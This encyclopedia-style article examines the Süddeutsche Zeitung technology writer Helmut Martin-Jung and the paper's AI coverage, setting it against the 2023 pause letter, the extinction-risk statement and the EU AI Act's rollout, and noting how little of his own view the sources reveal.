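# Helmut Martin-Jung's reporting and commentary on artificial intelligence in the Süddeutsche Zeitung

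## The journalist, the newspaper and the AI debates of the period

Helmut Martin-Jung is a German journalist who has written about technology for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a Munich daily newspaper. He started there in the 1980s and worked on several desks before technology became his main subject. His signed articles cover quantum computers, data centres, automation software and the introduction of artificial intelligence in offices.

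Most of the public record of Martin-Jung's career comes from author notes in *Ziel Zero* (2022), an advertising supplement that the Süddeutsche Zeitung's publisher made with the IT company Atos. Alongside Atos's promotional pieces, it reprints SZ articles, including five by Martin-Jung, each ending with a few lines about him. According to these notes, which vary between articles, he began in local news, then worked with the *Chef vom Dienst*, the duty editor who gets each day's paper out on time, and on the news desk, with seven years at the paper's website, SZ.de, in between. One note dates his start to the 1980s and another to "a good 30 years" earlier, which both fit if he joined near the end of that decade. The notes mention no earlier employer, only that he had first thought of becoming a musician, then a teacher. They also give no job title, so "technology writer" is a safer label than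 "correspondent" or "editor".

His beat, as the notes have it, is technology that shapes everyday life, from the supercomputers that calculate a weather forecast to the phones on which people look it up. All five mention his fascination with digitalisation and artificial intelligence. One adds that he knows no technology has yet come without unwanted side effects. That is a line of self-description in a promotional booklet, and it would be a mistake to build much on it. The five articles first appeared between March 2018 and February 2021, so all of them predate the events that made AI a subject for the front page. (One carries the byline "Helmut-Martin Jung", which anyone searching an archive should know.)

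### The newspaper and its other technology writers

The SZ first appeared on 6 October 1945 and is one of Germany's largest dailies. The tabloid *Bild* sells more copies, although some descriptions call the SZ the country's largest daily. The encyclopedia article *Süddeutsche Zeitung* places it on the centre-left, lists "liberal" and "social-liberal" among its usual labels, and names the regional publishing group Südwestdeutsche Medien Holding as its owner. Its readers are spread well beyond Bavaria, and many no longer read it on paper. Editor-in-chief Judith Wittwer describes two apps in *Five questions for Judith Wittwer*, a questionnaire from bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital change. One offers quick news and longer reports, and the other lets readers see the next day's edition the evening before. Wittwer also says there that something is lost when people can always ask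 an AI straight away, because reflection sometimes suffers. Her remark concerns people's habits and does not establish the paper's position on AI.

No single person or section has ever handled all of the SZ's technology coverage. Some of it comes from the business pages and some from the *Feuilleton*, the culture and ideas section, which Andrian Kreye ran from 2007 to 2020. Kreye had spent almost twenty years as a reporter in New York. He is now the paper's editor-at-large, according to *Andrian Kreye*, a profile by the Munich technology conference DLD.

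The Süddeutsche Zeitung supplement includes a good example of Kreye's signed opinion pieces. In October 2019 Google had announced that its quantum chip could beat any conventional supercomputer at one calculation, which had no practical use. Kreye responded that half-informed fear and blind enthusiasm both do great harm to debates about new technology. He argued that American euphoria had allowed the digital companies to go unchecked, while European hesitation had left the continent far behind. To show that timing matters, he said that society had discussed nuclear power much too late but biotechnology early enough, a contrast that is perhaps too neat.

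In the same supplement, in September 2020, the long-standing SZ technology writer Thorsten Riedl reported that researchers disagreed about how automation would affect jobs. Some earlier studies had predicted the loss of half of all jobs or more, while later ones were much less alarming. Riedl cited two labour-market researchers who recalled a 1978 *Spiegel* cover with the message that progress makes people unemployed. Much of the employment debate of 2023 was therefore already familiar.

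Among the current staff, Jannis Brühl has the widest remit. He heads the digital and finance team and has written about AI and the big technology companies for ten years, according to Medientage's *Jannis Brühl*, a speaker profile from a media conference. Bits & Pretzels' *Jannis Brühl*, a similar profile from a founders' festival, also lists his January 2026 book, whose title refers to tech oligarchs and the end of democracy as we know it. Max Muth has covered digital affairs since 2018, and Journalismfund's *Max Muth* lists work ranging from ransomware investigations to AI ethics. Simon Berlin reports on social media and AI and co-writes a newsletter on social networks, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Simon Berlin*.

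A reader who vaguely remembers that "the SZ warned about AI" may be thinking of Brühl or Kreye, whose writing is not evidence of what Martin-Jung thinks.

### ChatGPT and the pause letter

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that responds to typed questions and instructions in ordinary prose. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request, already existed. OpenAI had introduced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and several image generators had come out earlier in 2022. But anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT for free and without technical knowledge, and a million people signed up within five days.

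The program uses a language model, software that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. OpenAI then trained it further for conversation. People wrote examples of good answers, others ranked the model's attempts from best to worst, and the company used those rankings to push the model towards answers that people prefer. No step in this process checks each sentence against the facts, so an answer could be fluent but wrong. The German civil-rights association Humanistische Union interviewed the chatbot itself in *Zwischen Falschinformation, menschenrechtlichen Problemen und kreativer Denkleistung*, and the introduction lists false information and degrading material among the problems.

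Journalists had a personal interest in the AI debates because the new software could passably imitate part of their work. *Tendenz*, the magazine of Bavaria's media regulator BLM, ran a cover essay by Simon Hurtz on how generative AI might help or harm journalism. Its headline was a question about what people can do that machines have not mastered.

OpenAI followed with a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, which is dated 22 March. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

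"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies did not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write common safety protocols, which independent specialists would audit. Newspapers often shortened the demand to "stop AI", although research on making existing systems more accurate and reliable could continue. The letter also asked lawmakers for measures including dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

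The signatories' reasons ranged from propaganda and the automation of satisfying jobs to nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us. Only the last is an existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Stefan Hügel, in *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar*, an introduction to AI risks for German readers, sets out the reasoning behind such appeals: an AI that improves itself ever faster could displace human beings in the long run, and development could pass a tipping point without anyone noticing at first. If that second claim is right, waiting for an unmistakable warning is a poor plan, and stopping early looks sensible even to someone who thinks the danger fairly unlikely. The case for a general halt is much weaker if people would notice trouble in time to react.

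The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose earlier work the letter cites, replied within days that it dwelt on imagined future powers and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They also wanted regulation, but of companies' present conduct. Other critics doubted that a pause was feasible, because nobody had a method for checking from outside what a laboratory was training, and a company that stopped alone would hand its lead to a rival.

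No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not then training GPT-5 but was continuing other work on top of GPT-4. Musk announced an AI company of his own in July. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the earlier appeal, signed this statement. It was presumably easier to sign because it did not commit them to stopping anything.

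The difference between the two texts helps a reader place a journalist in this argument. A person can take extinction seriously and still think a six-month halt unworkable, or want a halt because of disinformation and jobs without having any opinion about extinction.

### The AI Act

Europe's main response was the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The Act is built around uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It bans a few uses outright, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. For high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, providers must manage risks, document and test the system, and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and artificial images, the main duty is to let people know that they are dealing with a machine or its products.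 Most other software faces few new obligations.

ChatGPT fitted badly into this scheme because a program that can draft a love letter or sift job applications has no single use to classify. Parliament and the member states therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. These rules were the most contested part of the final talks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves, partly out of concern for European start-ups. The deal negotiators reached that December nevertheless included binding rules. Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, the Council of member states gave final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

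Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to catch the most capable systems. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, these rules let a company train as large a model as it likes, provided that it meets the conditions. Approval of the AI Act is therefore not evidence that a writer supported the pause letter, or vice versa.

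The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start for most of the high-risk rules. By September 2025, contributors to the *AI Act* collection on Verfassungsblog, a German site for constitutional law, were describing a shift in Brussels towards "simplification" through omnibus packages, which amend several laws at once. In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. Whether a particular high-risk duty binds a company today depends on that amendment as well as on the 2024 timetable. Member states have also begun to pass their own laws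 alongside the Act, starting with Italy's national AI law in October 2025.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, thought the law could become a global benchmark, but only with effective enforcement, cooperation inside and outside Europe, and an ability to keep up with the technology. Effective enforcement was delayed, because for a year the providers of general-purpose models had duties under the law but the Commission had no power to fine them for a breach.

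On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

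## What the signed articles and studies of the press show

Searches for Martin-Jung's name turn up no signed article, interview or commentary on ChatGPT, the pause letter or the AI Act. He may well have written some that the searches missed, since a newspaper's technology writer could hardly avoid ChatGPT in 2023 and the SZ keeps much of its archive behind a paywall. Without those texts, it is unknown what he thinks generative AI will do to work, schools and the media, whether he considers existential risk serious enough to justify a pause, and whether he thinks the AI Act is a good law. The five articles in the Atos supplement are too early to show his views on these questions.

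Other people's work for the SZ is much easier to find, and even there it takes some care to work out whose opinion is whose. Perlentaucher's *ChatGPT*, a running collection of press summaries on a German culture site, includes three SZ writers among its entries for 2025. Benedikt Peters interviewed the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer, who said that in ten years ChatGPT and similar programs would by no means have replaced all jobs. That is Pfeiffer's forecast, and Peters may have asked for it because he agreed, because he doubted it or because readers were worried. (It is also a modest forecast. Half of all jobs could disappear and it would still be right.)

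Two weeks later Andrian Kreye reported that the AI company Anthropic was expected to compensate authors whose books it had used illegally as training data. The news item does not show whether Kreye thought the payment fair. Marie Schmidt commented on labels that certify novels as the work of human beings, remarking that the difference between a text "written" by a human and one of human "authorship" would make an interesting literature seminar. Her remark is not an argument for or against the labels. Martin-Jung's absence from these entries means little, because Perlentaucher mostly follows culture pages and public debates, and a technology writer could publish a great deal about ChatGPT without appearing there.

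Martin-Jung's absence from an early paper for the German parliament is no more informative. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) uses many press articles to explain the new chatbots to members of the Bundestag. Its bibliography includes an SZ article by Kreye and none by Martin-Jung, but Albrecht was collecting material about a technology, not surveying newspapers, and finished a month after the pause letter. The headline of Kreye's article, "Im Tal der Ahnungsvollen" ("In the valley of those full of foreboding"), plays on an old East German joke about a "valley of the clueless". Editors often write headlines, so the foreboding may not reflect Kreye's own view.

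Albrecht also wrote that hype brings a technology attention and public debate, but raises expectations too high and can distract from the conditions under which companies develop and use the technology. Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar complaint about the pause letter.

In early 2019 the SZ's culture section left much of the subject to outside writers. It ran a series of essays from "Possible Minds", the literary agent John Brockman's project to bring scientists and humanities scholars together to think about AI, and added replies from Europe. One essay was by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and one reply was by Sarah Spiekermann, who works on AI ethics in Vienna. Brockman's book from the same project includes chapters by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who takes the extinction risk seriously, and Steven Pinker, who thinks such fears are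 misplaced. With views this far apart in the project, printing essays from it did not mean endorsing each one. The editors gave their own view in a short introduction, calling AI an epochal leap that raises questions no single discipline can answer. This explains why they invited so many contributors, but not how dangerous they thought AI was.

Notices from the people whom the SZ interviews are an even less reliable guide, because they often don't mention the journalist. In early 2025 the paper asked German AI entrepreneurs whether Europe could still catch up with the United States and China. According to moresophy's *In dialog with the Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2025), the company's founder, Heiko Beier, recommended that European firms stop chasing the technology giants and build on their own strengths, for example with transparent, measurable AI for particular industries. Beier may be right,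 but he has a commercial interest in this view. moresophy then promises to explain why Europe is not lagging behind, although the SZ had posed an open question and whoever wrote the article may have reached a different conclusion.

The same problem affects two SZ pieces from 2026 that come closer to the debate about AI risk. In one, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx discussed whether AI should make life-and-death decisions, and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin warned about technolibertarianism in the United States. *Alena Buyx Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026), a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where Buyx is a principal investigator, describes the piece but does not identify the journalist, and the warning is Nida-Rümelin's whoever wrote it up.

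The other piece was about whether language models had hit a dead end. MCML's *Angela Schöllig Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026) reports the roboticist's answer that AI does very well at complex cognitive tasks but still lacks a basic, intuitive understanding of the physical world. This gap is a serious problem for a robot that has to move safely around a kitchen, but it does not show that language models have stopped improving. The question is also not evidence that the interviewer thought they had.

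On the newspaper as a whole, Viol (2026), in *Der Geist in der Maschine*, a commentary for the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, places critics of AI in journalism at the *taz* and the SZ, and its defenders at the publisher Springer and the *Berliner Zeitung*. Viol argues that both camps overlook how little human authorship guarantees, since respected media breach journalistic standards even without AI. The division into camps is an aside in Viol's polemic and concerns the use of AI in newsrooms. Someone who opposes that use does not necessarily support a pause in AI training or the AI Act.

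Firmer evidence would have to come from a content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of articles from a fixed period for topic and tone, then count the results. Neither Viol nor Albrecht attempted one. Such a count could show whether the SZ warns about AI more often than its competitors do, but it would pool the work of many writers, and Martin-Jung could be an exception to any overall pattern.
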